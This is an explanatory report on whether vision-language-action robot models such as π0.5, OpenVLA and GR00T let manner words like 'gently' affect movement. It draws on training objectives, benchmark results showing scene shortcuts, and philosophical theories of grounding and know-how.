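# Whether the words a robot's foundation model understands control how it moves

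## How a robot model turns an instruction into movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Its builders take a model already trained on text and images from the web and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The model learns a good deal from the web data about how people use words, including "gently", "slowly" and "carefully", but this knowledge may not affect how the arm moves. An instruction such as "gently put the mug on the plate" passes through several stages before it reaches the motors, and a word can lose its influence at any of them.

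### From text to vectors

Software first cuts the instruction into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. An image encoder does the same with patches of the camera pictures. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), the first in a series of models from the US company Physical Intelligence, also takes in the angles of the robot's joints. All these vectors then go through a transformer, a network that repeatedly updates each vector using the others through attention, a kind of weighted sum. After some layers, the vector for "gently" also contains some information about "put" and "mug".

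This part of the VLA is called the backbone, and its starting weights come from the pretrained model. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open model from Stanford, Berkeley and other institutions. Its backbone combines the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 with two image encoders. NVIDIA's GR00T family of models for humanoid robots began with a smaller backbone, Eagle-2, in *GR00T N1* (2025).

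There is fair evidence that what the backbone learned from the web affects the robot's behaviour, at least for nouns. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, left the web data out of the training mixture, and the robot became clearly worse at picking the right object when the robot data contained no objects of that kind. In the earlier π0 experiments, a version with a pretrained backbone also followed step-by-step commands more accurately than a version without one, though the second model was much smaller (470 million parameters against 3.3 billion), which may explain part of the gap. Both experiments concern words for objects and places, so neither shows whether a word like "gently" affects how the robot moves.

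### Learning from demonstrations

The backbone cannot move anything yet. It acquires that ability by imitation learning: a person steers the robot through a task by remote control, software records the images and the commands, and someone attaches a line of text that describes the task. OpenVLA learned from 970,000 such demonstrations, π0 from more than 10,000 hours of them. Training adjusts the network so that it reproduces the recorded commands. For π0.5, Black and colleagues write the objective as maximising, on average over the dataset,

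log π(A | o, ℓ)

Here, o is what the robot observes at a given moment (images and joint positions), ℓ is the instruction, and A is an action chunk, a short sequence of movement commands that the model predicts together. π is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded chunk.

This expression measures how closely the predicted commands match the recording, not whether the movement fits the words, so the effect of "gently" depends on what the recordings contain. If people moved more softly in the demonstrations with "gently" in the label, a model that uses the word predicts the commands better, and training strengthens the connection. If they moved the same way with and without the word in the label, it doesn't help predict the commands, and the best-fitting model ignores it. If the word never occurs in the labels, training on the demonstrations doesn't determine its effect, and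 any effect it has on the arm is left over from pretraining.

Robot datasets rarely seem to meet the first of these conditions. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) write in *TempoBridge* that in existing VLAs, language specifies what the robot should achieve, while how it does so remains implicit in the demonstrations. In an NVIDIA tutorial, for example, the developer records 400 demonstrations of a humanoid moving an apple, and one line in a configuration file attaches the same sentence, "move the apple to the plate", to all of them. Because the instruction never varies within that dataset, none of its words can help a model predict anything.

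Selecting which episodes to train on may narrow the range further. For the last training stage of π0.5, Black and colleagues kept only successful episodes below a fixed length. This is a sensible way to make a robot efficient, and it probably also removes the slowest examples.

NVIDIA keeps the language component of GR00T N1's backbone frozen during this training, so what the model learned about "gently" from web text stays mostly unchanged, and only the other components can learn to use it.

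### Action tokens and action experts

OpenVLA generates movement commands the way a language model generates text, by predicting tokens. Each command has seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. The developers divided each number's usual range (the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data) into 256 equal bins, and gave each bin a token by overwriting the 256 least used entries in Llama 2's vocabulary. The model predicts one token for each number, and training penalises wrong tokens with cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models. *SA-VLA* (2026) criticises this binning as too coarse. A finer alternative, FAST, converts a stretch of movement into frequencies with a cosine transform and then compresses the result into tokens.

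The π and GR00T models use an action expert instead, a separate network that turns the backbone's output into continuous movement commands. It learns by flow matching, which means learning to transform random noise into a plausible action chunk. In the notation of Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, x₁ is a recorded chunk and x₀ is a piece of random noise of the same size. For some t between 0 and 1, the training program mixes the two:

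xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

As t rises from 0 to 1, the mixture travels from the noise to the recorded chunk at the constant velocity x₁ − x₀. The action expert receives the mixture, the value of t and the backbone's output (here o), and has to predict that velocity. Its loss is the average squared error:

L = E ‖ v(xₜ, t, o) − (x₁ − x₀) ‖²

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chunk were a single command of 0.6 and the noise were −0.4. At t = 0.5 the mixture is 0.1 and the correct answer is 1.0. When the robot acts there is no recording to aim at, so the program starts from fresh noise and repeatedly adds a small step along the predicted velocity. π0 takes ten such steps to produce a chunk of 50 commands, and GR00T N1 takes four to produce 16. (The papers on both models print the target as noise minus action, which has the wrong sign for their own stepping rule. The version above is consistent.)

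Every chunk starts from different noise, so the same scene and sentence yield slightly different movements. Any comparison between two instructions, including one that tests the effect of "gently", has to allow for this variation. The word "gently" enters the loss only through o. In π0 and π0.5, the action expert attends to the backbone's vectors through attention layers that the two networks share. The newer GR00T N1.7 has separate layers for this, and by default it attends to the language tokens only in every fourth layer.

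π0.5 has one more stage at which a word can drop out. Before it moves, the model generates a short subtask such as "pick up the plate". By the authors' own factorisation, the action chunk then depends on that text and on the observation, and no longer on the user's sentence. If the model boils "gently put the mug on the plate" down to "pick up the mug", then "gently" is gone before the action expert starts. Not every experiment runs the model in this way: Lee and colleagues describe the π0.5 policy in their tests as producing its chunks from the observation and the instruction.

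Both families gained new models in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, call their model "steerable", and The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes its components. NVIDIA (2026) released GR00T N1.7. Research on language has been slower to adopt newer models, and both Lee and colleagues and Wulff and Cangelosi were still using π0.5 in October 2026.

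| Model | Backbone | How it produces actions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Prismatic-7B, which contains Llama 2 | Action tokens, one command at a time | *OpenVLA* |
| π0 | PaliGemma, 3 billion parameters | Action expert of 300 million parameters | Black and colleagues |
| π0.5 | PaliGemma | FAST tokens in the first training stage, an action expert added in the second | Black and colleagues |
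| π0.7 | Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | Action expert of 860 million parameters | The Decoder |
| GR00T N1 | Eagle-2, 1.34 billion parameters | Diffusion transformer with flow matching | *GR00T N1* |
| GR00T N1.7 | Cosmos-Reason2-2B | Diffusion transformer with 32 layers | NVIDIA |

### From commands to motors

An action chunk is only a list of targets. π0.5 outputs target poses for the arms and gripper fifty times a second, and a proportional-derivative (PD) controller turns them into motor effort, with no trajectory planner or collision check in between. The controller, which has no access to the instruction, pushes each joint harder the further it is from its target and damps the push according to how fast that error is changing.

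The word "gently" can therefore affect the movement only through the targets. At fifty targets a second, spacing them 4 millimetres apart moves the hand at about 0.2 metres per second, and spacing them 2 millimetres apart halves that speed. The targets determine force less directly. Force depends on how far the target lies beyond the surface the hand is touching and on the controller's settings, unless the model has a force channel, an output through which it can command contact force as well as position.

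On its 50 Hz robots, π0 computes a new chunk every half second and executes 25 commands in the meantime without new observations of the scene. If the mug touches the plate during that interval, the contact can't affect the model's output until the next chunk, so the targets must already allow for a gentle landing.

The controller also affects the training data. It produces the joint targets that the model later learns to imitate, and a different controller would produce different targets for the same motion. NVIDIA therefore advises developers to choose the controller before they record any data.

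### What a success rate measures

Much of the testing takes place in simulation, very often on a benchmark called *LIBERO*, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to study how robots keep learning over a sequence of tasks. It has 130 tasks, each with a short instruction and 50 demonstrations by human operators. Three suites of ten tasks vary one thing at a time: where a bowl stands, which object to move, or what to do in an otherwise fixed scene. A fourth suite of 100 tasks mixes these variations, and researchers often use its ten long tasks as a separate test set.

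A LIBERO task ends when a set of logical conditions is met. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the drawer must be open and the bowl must be inside. For the mug, the condition would be On(mug, plate). The success rate is the share of attempts that reach this state within the time limit. An attempt counts as a success whether the robot puts the mug down gently or hard.

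A robot's success rate tests its understanding of some words in an instruction better than others. Target words, such as "mug" and "plate", identify the object or place involved, while manner words, such as "gently", describe how to carry out the action. A success rate doesn't test manner words. At best it tests target words, because a robot can also succeed by a scene shortcut, choosing the action from the look of the scene instead of from the instruction. Liu and colleagues found a hint of this in 2023, in experiments with much smaller networks than today's VLAs. Pretrained language embeddings of full task descriptions worked no better than embeddings of bare task numbers.

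A task success rate doesn't show whether the robot followed each word of an instruction. Black and colleagues partly solve this for target words in the π0.5 evaluation by counting how often the robot selects the object in the command separately from how often it puts that object in the right place. For manner words, Lee and colleagues show that a robot can complete most tasks even when the words barely affect its movement. When they added "quickly" and "slowly" to LIBERO instructions, π0.5 completed 93.6% of the tasks. Among the successful runs they could compare, the robot moved faster under "quickly" 52.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

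### Four claims about a manner word

The claim that a VLA "understands" the word "gently" may mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

1. The output is sensitive to the word. Delete "gently", or put another word in its place, and the predicted commands change. Any change counts as language sensitivity, whether or not it is the right one.
2. The word is encoded. A simple classifier can recover from the model's internal states whether the instruction contained "gently".
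3. The encoded word causally affects the action. An experimenter alters the internal state that carries the word, leaves the rest alone, and the movement changes.
4. The action changes in the direction that the word implies. This is instruction adherence.

The list runs from weak to strong evidence of control over movement, but the order is not strict, since a model may encode a word that has no effect on its output. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that concepts from pretraining survive inside trained VLAs. They add that this does not prove a causal link to behaviour, and that testing for one requires intervening on the concepts. Wulff and Cangelosi intervene on internal states, but they score every prediction against the original demonstration, so their experiments show, in their words, "whether and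 where language causally influences the action, not whether it is interpreted correctly".

Instruction adherence is a physical quantity, and a short formula will do for it:

adherence = s × [ m(with the word) − m(without it) ]

m is the average of some physical measure, such as speed or grip force, over repeated runs. s is +1 if the word implies more of that quantity and −1 if it implies less. The scenes, the starting positions and the random seeds must match, so that the manner word is the only difference. One can also compare two opposite words, such as "quickly" and "slowly", instead of a word and its absence.

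In an invented example, a robot puts the mug on the plate four times without the word "gently", and the peak force between mug and plate is 12, 14, 13 and 13 newtons, an average of 13. In four runs with "gently", the peak force is 9, 10, 8 and 9 newtons, an average of 9. The word implies less force, so s is −1, and adherence is −1 × (9 − 13) = 4 newtons. If the average had risen to 17, adherence would be −4 newtons, and the model would be sensitive to the word but change the force in the wrong direction. An average of 12.8 would give an adherence of 0.2 newtons, which is too small to support a conclusion because the runs without the word vary by much more than that.

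A careful test would include a control instruction with an added word that has no physical meaning, such as "please", because any extra token may slightly change the output. The test also needs a rule for which part of the movement to measure. Lee and colleagues compute the gripper's speed from its successive positions, drop the first and last quarter of the samples in each segment, and average the rest. They include only successful runs, which keeps failed attempts from affecting the average speeds but also excludes runs in which the robot moves too fast and drops a mug.

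The formula does not specify which measure to use for each word. Speed is the obvious choice for "slowly", but "gently" might mean a lower peak force on the plate, a lighter grip on the mug, or a slower approach just before contact. A robot could slow down while squeezing harder, so the experimenter has to decide what "gently" means and choose a measure for it before the test.

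## What theories of meaning say it takes to understand "gently"

A backbone has processed the word "gently" in many sentences before developers connect it to a robot. Philosophers and linguists disagree about what a system can learn about a word from sentences alone. Most of their theories predate VLAs, and most deal with nouns, so applying them to a word for a way of moving takes some work. The theories differ on whether knowledge from text should affect how the arm moves without practice.

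### Words defined by other words

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) asks how the symbols inside a computer could mean something to the system itself, and not only to the people who read its output. Harnad's example is a person who has to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more entries. In an English dictionary, "gently" may likewise lead to "softly", "softly" to "lightly", and "lightly" back to "gently". Harnad adds in a note that access to all of Chinese literature wouldn't help either. A model trained on text is in roughly that situation.

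His solution is to tie a basic set of words to perception. An iconic representation is an analogue copy of what reaches the senses, which is enough to tell two inputs apart. A categorical representation keeps only the features that distinguish members of a category from everything else, so the system can name what it perceives. Once "horse" and "stripes" have such representations, "zebra" can be defined as "horse & stripes", and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one. If "light", "slow" and "touch" were tied to perception in the same way, "gently" might get its meaning from them.

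Harnad's account, however, is about recognition. A robot with a pressure sensor could tell a gentle touch from a rough one and still be unable to produce a gentle one. Harnad sets motor skills aside in a footnote, assuming that the sensory account will carry over to them. This omission matters a great deal for "gently" but hardly at all for "mug", since understanding "mug" is mostly a matter of picking out the right object. Pictures probably also help less with "gently", since a photograph of a hand on a mug barely shows how hard the hand is pressing.

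Harnad's later dialogue with GPT-4, *Language Writ Large* (2024), distinguishes direct grounding, through the senses and movement, from indirect grounding, through verbal descriptions. It also distinguishes T2, a Turing test of words alone, from T3, which also tests what a robot can do and requires its words to be grounded in those abilities. A VLA that explains "gently" perfectly and then slams the mug down has shown a little of the verbal ability T2 tests, but none of the grounded physical ability T3 adds.

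Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, reach the more sweeping conclusion that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation, M ⊆ E × I, which pairs each expression e with the communicative intents i that people can use it to evoke. Text contains only the expressions, so the model has no signal from which to learn the pairs. In their best-known example, an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistics of their messages, and then takes the place of one of them. It can keep up small talk, but when the other castaway sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it cannot build one because it does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to.

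*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that language models now often give plausible answers to questions like the catapult one. The octopus argument is therefore a poor guide to what text models can write. It is more convincing as a claim about action, because good written advice on handling eggs doesn't determine how hard a particular gripper should close.

Two other thought experiments from Bender and Koller are closer to a robot's situation. In one, a model trains on Java programs without ever seeing their inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to link the two, and then has to answer questions about a photograph. Bender and Koller intend both tests to be unfair, since the training data lack the link that each test requires. A VLA whose robot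 data never include the word "gently" is in a similar position. Its web text includes the word, and its demonstrations may include soft and hard movements, but nothing pairs the word with the movements. The analogy is imperfect, because the demonstrations do pair other words with movements. Bender and Koller accept that a system can learn meaning from such pairings, to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. Their argument therefore has to be applied word by word, and does not rule out understanding in VLAs as a class.

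### Five kinds of grounding

Part of the dispute comes from the word "grounding", which Coelho Mollo and Millière divide into five relations. The examples for "gently" in the last column are this report's own.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | What it could be for "gently" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and something in the world | The property that gentle actions share |
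| Sensorimotor | A word and the system's own sensory or motor representations | A stored pattern of light touch |
| Relational | A word and other words | Close to "softly", opposite to "roughly" |
| Communicative | The interpretations of two speakers | A nurse and a patient agree on what counts as gentle |
| Epistemic | A word and an entry in a knowledge base | A list of safe grip forces |

They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, since the other four kinds connect one representation to another without explaining how any representation connects to the world. The final version of the paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for referential grounding. The system's internal states must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given those states the function of carrying this information.

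A model trained on text can meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who write "gently" have handled eggs and babies, and that experience shapes how they use the word. Similarly, most people can talk about enriched uranium even though they know of it only from others. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point mainly to fine-tuning on human feedback. If raters reward true answers, training favours internal states that help the model get the facts right.

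On this account, the backbone's "gently" may well refer to gentle action even if the arm ignores the word, because training selected the backbone's states for producing good sentences. In a 2026 blog post, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the two philosophers write that attaching a language model to a robotic body does not by itself give it new reference. That depends on whether training selected the model's states for carrying information that guides successful behaviour. They think training did this for at least some states in VLAs such as the π models. It did so for the state that carries "gently" only if the word helped to predict the recorded commands.

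Imitation learning raises a further difficulty, which one of Coelho Mollo and Millière's own thought experiments illustrates. They imagine an implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person perceives and does over a lifetime, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of such recordings. The network's words would have the richest possible links to sensation and movement. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that this alone would make the words refer to anything, since the network only receives data that people produced by interacting with the world. A VLA trained on demonstrations looks like a small version of that network. It is trained to match the recordings, and success affects its training only because people recorded successful attempts. The blog post seems to treat this as selection for success, but the thought experiment gives some reason to doubt that.

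Others doubt the whole solution. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved. Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment below the blog post, objects that engineers also select the internal states of a PID controller because those states guide successful behaviour. A PID controller is a close relative of the PD controller in a robot arm. If selection for success is enough for meaning, the controller would seem to have it too.

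The most useful evidence for robotics in this debate concerns whether the relations between words resemble the relations between the things they describe. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2022 experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who gave the language model GPT-3 a few colour words with their RGB codes and then asked for the codes of other colours. GPT-3 did well, and it managed something similar with words for directions in a grid drawn in text. The relations between colour words in text are evidently close enough to the relations between colours that the model could match other words to their codes after a few examples.

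Manner words may work in the same way. "Gently", "firmly" and "roughly" form an order, and pairing a few such words with forces might be enough to determine which forces the others refer to. Some pairings are necessary, because the same order of words fits rising force, rising speed and rising noise equally well. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the general point that mappings between two structured sets are easy to find, so a mapping alone doesn't establish what a representation is about.

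### Knowing that and knowing how

A backbone could meet all of these conditions and still have only facts about gentleness. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that knowing facts, however many, is not enough for skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* quotes his remark that no set of truths would turn a stupid player into a clever one. Ryle also argued that if acting intelligently always required considering a proposition first, there would be a regress. Considering a proposition is itself something people do well or badly, so it would require considering another proposition first, and nobody could ever start.

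Ryle adapted another version of the regress from Lewis Carroll, and it suits robots better. A student accepts the premises of an argument but fails to see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the rule that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The student accepts this too but still fails to see that the conclusion follows, because the student still has to apply the rule. Similarly, a robot's backbone might produce the sentence "gently means with low force", and then "low force means less than five newtons". The second sentence is more exact, but the arm will not move more softly unless some component can turn the sentence into commands. In a VLA, that component is trained to do this from demonstrations.

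Intellectualists, who hold the opposite view, reply that people often act on a fact without considering it first. Someone leaving a room turns the doorknob automatically, using the knowledge that turning it opens the door. Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argue that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. In a simple version of the theory, knowing how to swim is knowing that a particular way of moving is a way to swim.

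If an instructor points at a swimmer and tells a pupil "that is a way in which you could swim too", the pupil learns a fact of the right form but may still not know how to swim. Many intellectualists answer this difficulty by saying that the pupil must know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which pointing doesn't supply. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that such modes cannot solve the problem, and other critics suspect that the phrase merely renames know-how.

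Carlotta Pavese's version of the idea is more precise and applies easily to machines. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a practical representation resembles a computer program in that it breaks a task down into the smallest operations the system can execute, so anyone who has the representation has the ability. A robot would represent "gently" practically if the word led to something its outputs can express, such as targets closer together or a target less far beyond the plate's surface. An arm that accepts only positions cannot execute "use little force". Ryle and Pavese disagree about what know-how is, but both would say that a backbone with only the English sentence lacks it.

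Philosophers of action have yet to explain how intentions, which people can put into words, interact with the motor representations that control muscles. They call this the interface problem. Some argue that motor representations are not conceptual. Engineers face a similar problem in connecting a robot model's backbone to its action expert.

### What the words ask of a movement

*Skill Generalization with Verbs* (Ma, Lam et al., 2024) borrows a distinction from the linguists Hovav and Levin. Result verbs, such as "open", specify the state an action brings about, while manner verbs, such as "scrub", specify how someone acts. Ma and colleagues trained a classifier to name the verb from five images of a moving object. Across 14 verbs, it was right 76.69% of the time on kinds of object it had not seen in training. They used only verbs that can be identified from the object, and noted that telling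 "throw" from "toss" also requires the movement of the arm. Identifying a manner adverb often requires the arm's movement too.

"Slowly" is the simplest of the three manner words that matter most here. It sets one quantity, speed, relative to what is normal for the act. An action a is slow if

v(a) < k · v₀(a)

where v(a) is its speed, v₀(a) is the usual speed for an action of that kind, and k is some number below 1. A slow sprint is faster than a brisk walk, so it isn't enough to know that "slowly" means low speed. The robot also needs v₀. Its own speed on the same task without the word is a natural choice, and the adherence formula already subtracts it.

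What counts as gentle depends on the object and the situation. A gentle push on a heavy door may take more force than a rough flick of a light switch. Roughly speaking, a gentle action keeps the contact force well below the level that would damage or disturb the thing touched, which differs for an egg, a mug and a patient's leg. Text could help a lot with learning these differences, because people often write about what breaks and what hurts. It is less likely to describe how a particular robot's commands relate to the force at its fingertips.

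"Carefully" describes attention to risk. It doesn't fix any single parameter of movement, because how someone moves depends on what could go wrong. Someone carrying a full cup carefully moves slowly and keeps it level, while someone threading a needle carefully is precise but not necessarily slow or light. Of the three words, "carefully" should therefore be the hardest to recognise from movement alone, and a test of it needs a task with a definite hazard.

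People who agree on which quantity "gently" describes may still disagree on the amount. For *Cross-modality Force and Language Embeddings for Natural Human-Robot Communication*, Tejwani, Velazquez and colleagues (2025) worked with physical therapists at a rehabilitation hospital near Boston. When a therapist says "I will lift your leg gently", the patient may not know how gentle that is until the therapist starts to push.

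They then ran two studies with the same 10 participants, aged 21 to 32, and a robot arm with a force sensor. In the first, each person received 42 phrases, such as "smoothly right" or "backward quickly", and moved the arm in a way they thought fit. In the second, participants held the arm as it made random movements of 1 to 4 seconds with forces between 0.5 and 15 newtons, and chose words to describe what they felt. Tejwani and colleagues report that one description, such as "gently left", could correspond to "remarkably different force profiles" in different people. That example is only an illustration, because their fixed vocabulary of 12 manner words included "softly" and "lightly" but not "gently", so the studies did not measure the variation for that word.

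The same difference between words appears in the network they trained to translate between phrases and forces. They scored its output by how similar the predicted words were to the correct ones, with 1 as a perfect match. The best version scored 0.58 for manner words and 0.78 for whole phrases. The phrase score is the average of the manner and direction scores, so the direction words must have scored about 0.98. People apparently differ more over what a soft push feels like than over what a push to the left feels like.

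So no single number of newtons can be the correct force for "gently" when scoring a robot. A test that required, say, less than 5 newtons would fail some movements that people call gentle and pass others that they don't. The adherence formula avoids this because it compares the robot only with itself. It doesn't test whether the resulting force falls within the range that several people produce. Tejwani and colleagues rescaled their recordings to allow for differences in strength between participants, so that the network would learn relative patterns instead of absolute forces.

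### Words as settings of a motor skill

Some researchers avoided the problem of transfer by connecting words directly to motor parameters. At Berkeley in the 1990s, David Bailey built a model that learned verbs such as "push" and "shove" from labelled actions of a simulated hand. The model stored each sense of a verb as a set of likely values for features such as force and direction. It used the same values to name an action and to carry out a command. Srini Narayanan used related motor schemas to model how verbs describe the stages of an action and how people apply words for movement to abstract subjects such as the economy.

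Spiegel and Konidaris (2021), in *Guided Policy Search for Parameterized Skills using Adverbs*, did something similar for adverbs. Their robot has a skill with a few adjustable parameters, τ. It tries the skill once, a person comments with an adverb phrase l, and a learned function Λ turns the comment into a correction:

τₜ₊₁ = τₜ + Λ(l, τₜ)

The correction depends on the current setting as well as on the phrase, so "faster" can mean a large change for one throw and a small one for another. Each training example for Λ comes from running the skill with two settings, describing the difference with an adverb, and recording the phrase with the change in τ. Λ receives each phrase as a short list of numbers. For example, "a little higher and much more to the left" becomes [1, −3] before rescaling.

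With 30 such examples, the method found the desired throw in a simulated ball-throwing task after 2.1 attempts on average, compared with 34.1 for a standard trial-and-error search. In a second task, a simulated arm had to slide a puck to a target. With 50 examples labelled by crowd workers, the method averaged 3.6 attempts and the standard search 16.3. The comparison somewhat favours the adverbs, because they indicate which way to change the movement, while the standard search receives only a score.

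Spiegel and Konidaris mention "crack the egg *gently*" as an example command, but their experiments cover only faster and slower, higher and lower, and left and right. Feedback is also easier to interpret than an initial instruction, because "slower" after a first attempt means slower than that attempt, whereas "slowly" at the outset requires the robot to have a norm already. And because each skill needs its own Λ, the method offers no way to transfer an adverb between skills. A VLA, by contrast, has one network for all tasks and extensive knowledge about words, but no parameter that anyone has labelled "force" or "speed".

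### What each theory predicts

Suppose first that the robot's training labels contain no manner words. Neither Harnad's account nor Bender and Koller's gives a reason to expect "gently" to soften the movement, since nothing has tied the word to contact or force. Ryle would say that the robot hasn't practiced moving gently, and Pavese would say that it doesn't represent gentle movement in terms of commands it can execute. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that the word may still refer to gentle action, but their theory explains what internal states are about and doesn't predict that those states will control an arm. Nouns are better grounded because the web data pair them with pictures. That fits the π0.5 experiment in which removing these data made the robot worse at selecting unfamiliar objects.

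The predictions differ when the labels contain some manner words, such as "slowly" and "lightly", but not "gently". Harnad's zebra example suggests that the robot could work out the new word by combining familiar ones. The colour experiments suggest that it could work out the word from its position relative to similar words. On Ryle's view, people acquire skill gradually through training, so we would expect the robot to succeed partially at best, and to do worse the more the new word requires things it has never practised.

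Tejwani and colleagues tried something close to this. They removed all examples of one manner word from training, tested the network on that word, and repeated the procedure for each word. The version that started from pretrained sentence embeddings reproduced the forces for unseen words most accurately. This is modest evidence that a network can use knowledge from text to produce the right force for a new word once it has learned how other words relate to force. However, the comparison was weak, because the alternative gave each word an arbitrary code, which carries no information about an unseen word. The data also came from only 10 people making simple hand movements.

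A third possibility is that the labels contain "gently" for only some objects. A separate mapping for each skill, as in Spiegel and Konidaris, would give the robot no information about how to handle a new object gently. A backbone that has learned from text that eggs break more easily than mugs might supply that information. If a robot that had practised "gently" only on mugs also loosened its grip on an egg, but only when the instruction contained the word, text knowledge would be a likely explanation.

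## Tests that change the instruction and keep the scene

Words that name the target object should be easy for a VLA to follow. The backbone learned "mug" from text paired with pictures, and a robot that can pick up one object on a table can often pick up the one next to it. An instruction swap tests whether the word determines which object the robot picks up. The experimenter leaves the scene as it is, asks for a different object, and records which one the robot reaches for. If the robot reliably switches to the newly named object, the word caused the switch, because nothing else changed.

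If the robot still goes for the old object after the instruction changes, the test doesn't show why. The model may have failed to encode the new word, or encoded it without using it, or the robot may lack practice with the movement. Like success rates, these tests don't measure the manner in which the robot carries out the task.

### The scene shortcut

Models that complete more than 90% of LIBERO's tasks often fail when the instruction changes but the scene stays the same. LIBERO tests robots on the tasks they trained on. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the instruction, the objects and the condition for success are the same as in training, and only the starting positions shift, by amounts too small to notice. A model can therefore score very well by linking each scene to one movement.

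Training discourages this only if the instruction adds something that the scene does not already reveal. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, derive a limit on how much it can add. For a given scene o, the uncertainty about the instruction ℓ, in bits, is

H(ℓ | o) = − Σ p(ℓ | o) · log₂ p(ℓ | o)

where the sum runs over all instructions that might accompany the scene. Two equally likely instructions make one bit. Averaged over scenes, this uncertainty limits the information that the instruction can add about the action A for someone who already sees the scene:

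I(ℓ; A | o) = H(ℓ | o) − H(ℓ | A, o) ≤ H(ℓ | o)

The middle expression is the uncertainty about the instruction before the action is known, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. This is how much information the action gives about the instruction and, because mutual information is symmetric, also how much the instruction gives about the action. The remaining uncertainty cannot be negative, so the bound follows.

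If every training scene comes with a single instruction, H(ℓ | o) is zero, and the instruction adds no information beyond the scene. A model that ignores the instruction can then predict the recorded commands as well as a model that uses it.

If a scene permits six equally likely requests, the uncertainty about the request is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, and a model that ignores the instruction will often predict the wrong movement. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *Encoded but Not in Control* that each scene in LIBERO's Object suite contains six objects, so each could have had six equally likely requests. But the demonstrations for each arrangement all have the same target, so the uncertainty in training is zero.

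Lian and colleagues conclude that such data prevent a model from learning to depend on the instruction. The bound alone supports only the weaker conclusion that using the instruction neither helps nor hurts the model. A pretrained model might therefore keep some tendency to use it.

Even when the scene leaves high uncertainty about the instruction, that uncertainty may be only about the words that name the target. LIBERO's Goal suite has ten tasks in one scene, so there are up to 3.3 bits of uncertainty about the instruction, but none of it is about "gently" if no label contains that word.

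### How far the scene alone takes a robot

To test how well a robot can perform from the scene alone, Lian and colleagues trained models that never received an instruction. The models had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL backbone and an action expert like GR00T's. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, the version without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a version with them. The test scenes and tasks closely resembled those in training, so the image was nearly always enough to identify the task.

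Lian and colleagues repeated the comparison on LIBERO. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran a related test on models trained with instructions, removing the text only when the robot acted. One of these models was OpenVLA-OFT, a later, fine-tuned version of OpenVLA. Each table cell gives the success rate with the instruction and then without it. The first column of results comes from Lian and colleagues, the others from Fang and colleagues.

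| LIBERO suite | Separate models trained with and without instructions | OpenVLA-OFT, text removed at test | π0, text removed at test | π0.5, text removed at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% → 90.2% | 97.6% → 83.2% | 96.8% → 28.0% | 98.8% → 68.2% |
| Object | 98.8% → 99.6% | 98.4% → 98.2% | 98.8% → 26.8% | 98.2% → 56.6% |
| Goal | 97.4% → 9.8% | 97.9% → 10.0% | 95.8% → 3.4% | 98.0% → 10.2% |
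| Long | 92.0% → 86.0% | 94.5% → 85.0% | 85.2% → 15.6% | 92.4% → 71.6% |

The Goal suite is the exception because its ten tasks share one scene. A robot that always carries out the same task there would score 10%, and three of the four models scored almost exactly that. In the Object suite, where the arrangement of objects reveals the target, the model that had never received an instruction did slightly better than the one that had.

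π0 lost most of its success in every suite. This shows language sensitivity, but it may have little to do with understanding, because an empty instruction is unlike anything in the training data and could disturb the model for that reason alone.

Lian and colleagues also trained on BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two collections of recordings from real robots in more varied scenes. The prediction error was about 60% higher without instructions than with them (0.13 versus 0.08), so the instructions evidently helped the model predict these recordings, although Lian and colleagues call the two errors comparable. In SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the training data, the model without instructions almost never succeeded, while a similar model trained with instructions had a 55.2% success rate. The scene shortcut seems to depend on the model recognising the scene.

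### Nonsense instructions and missing objects

Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" in a LIBERO task with "xxx" or "fdsgfdsgsd". The arm followed nearly the same path and grasped the salad dressing. They then kept the original instruction and changed the scene. When they put a can of alphabet soup where the dressing had been, the robot took the soup, and when they left the place empty, the gripper closed on nothing.

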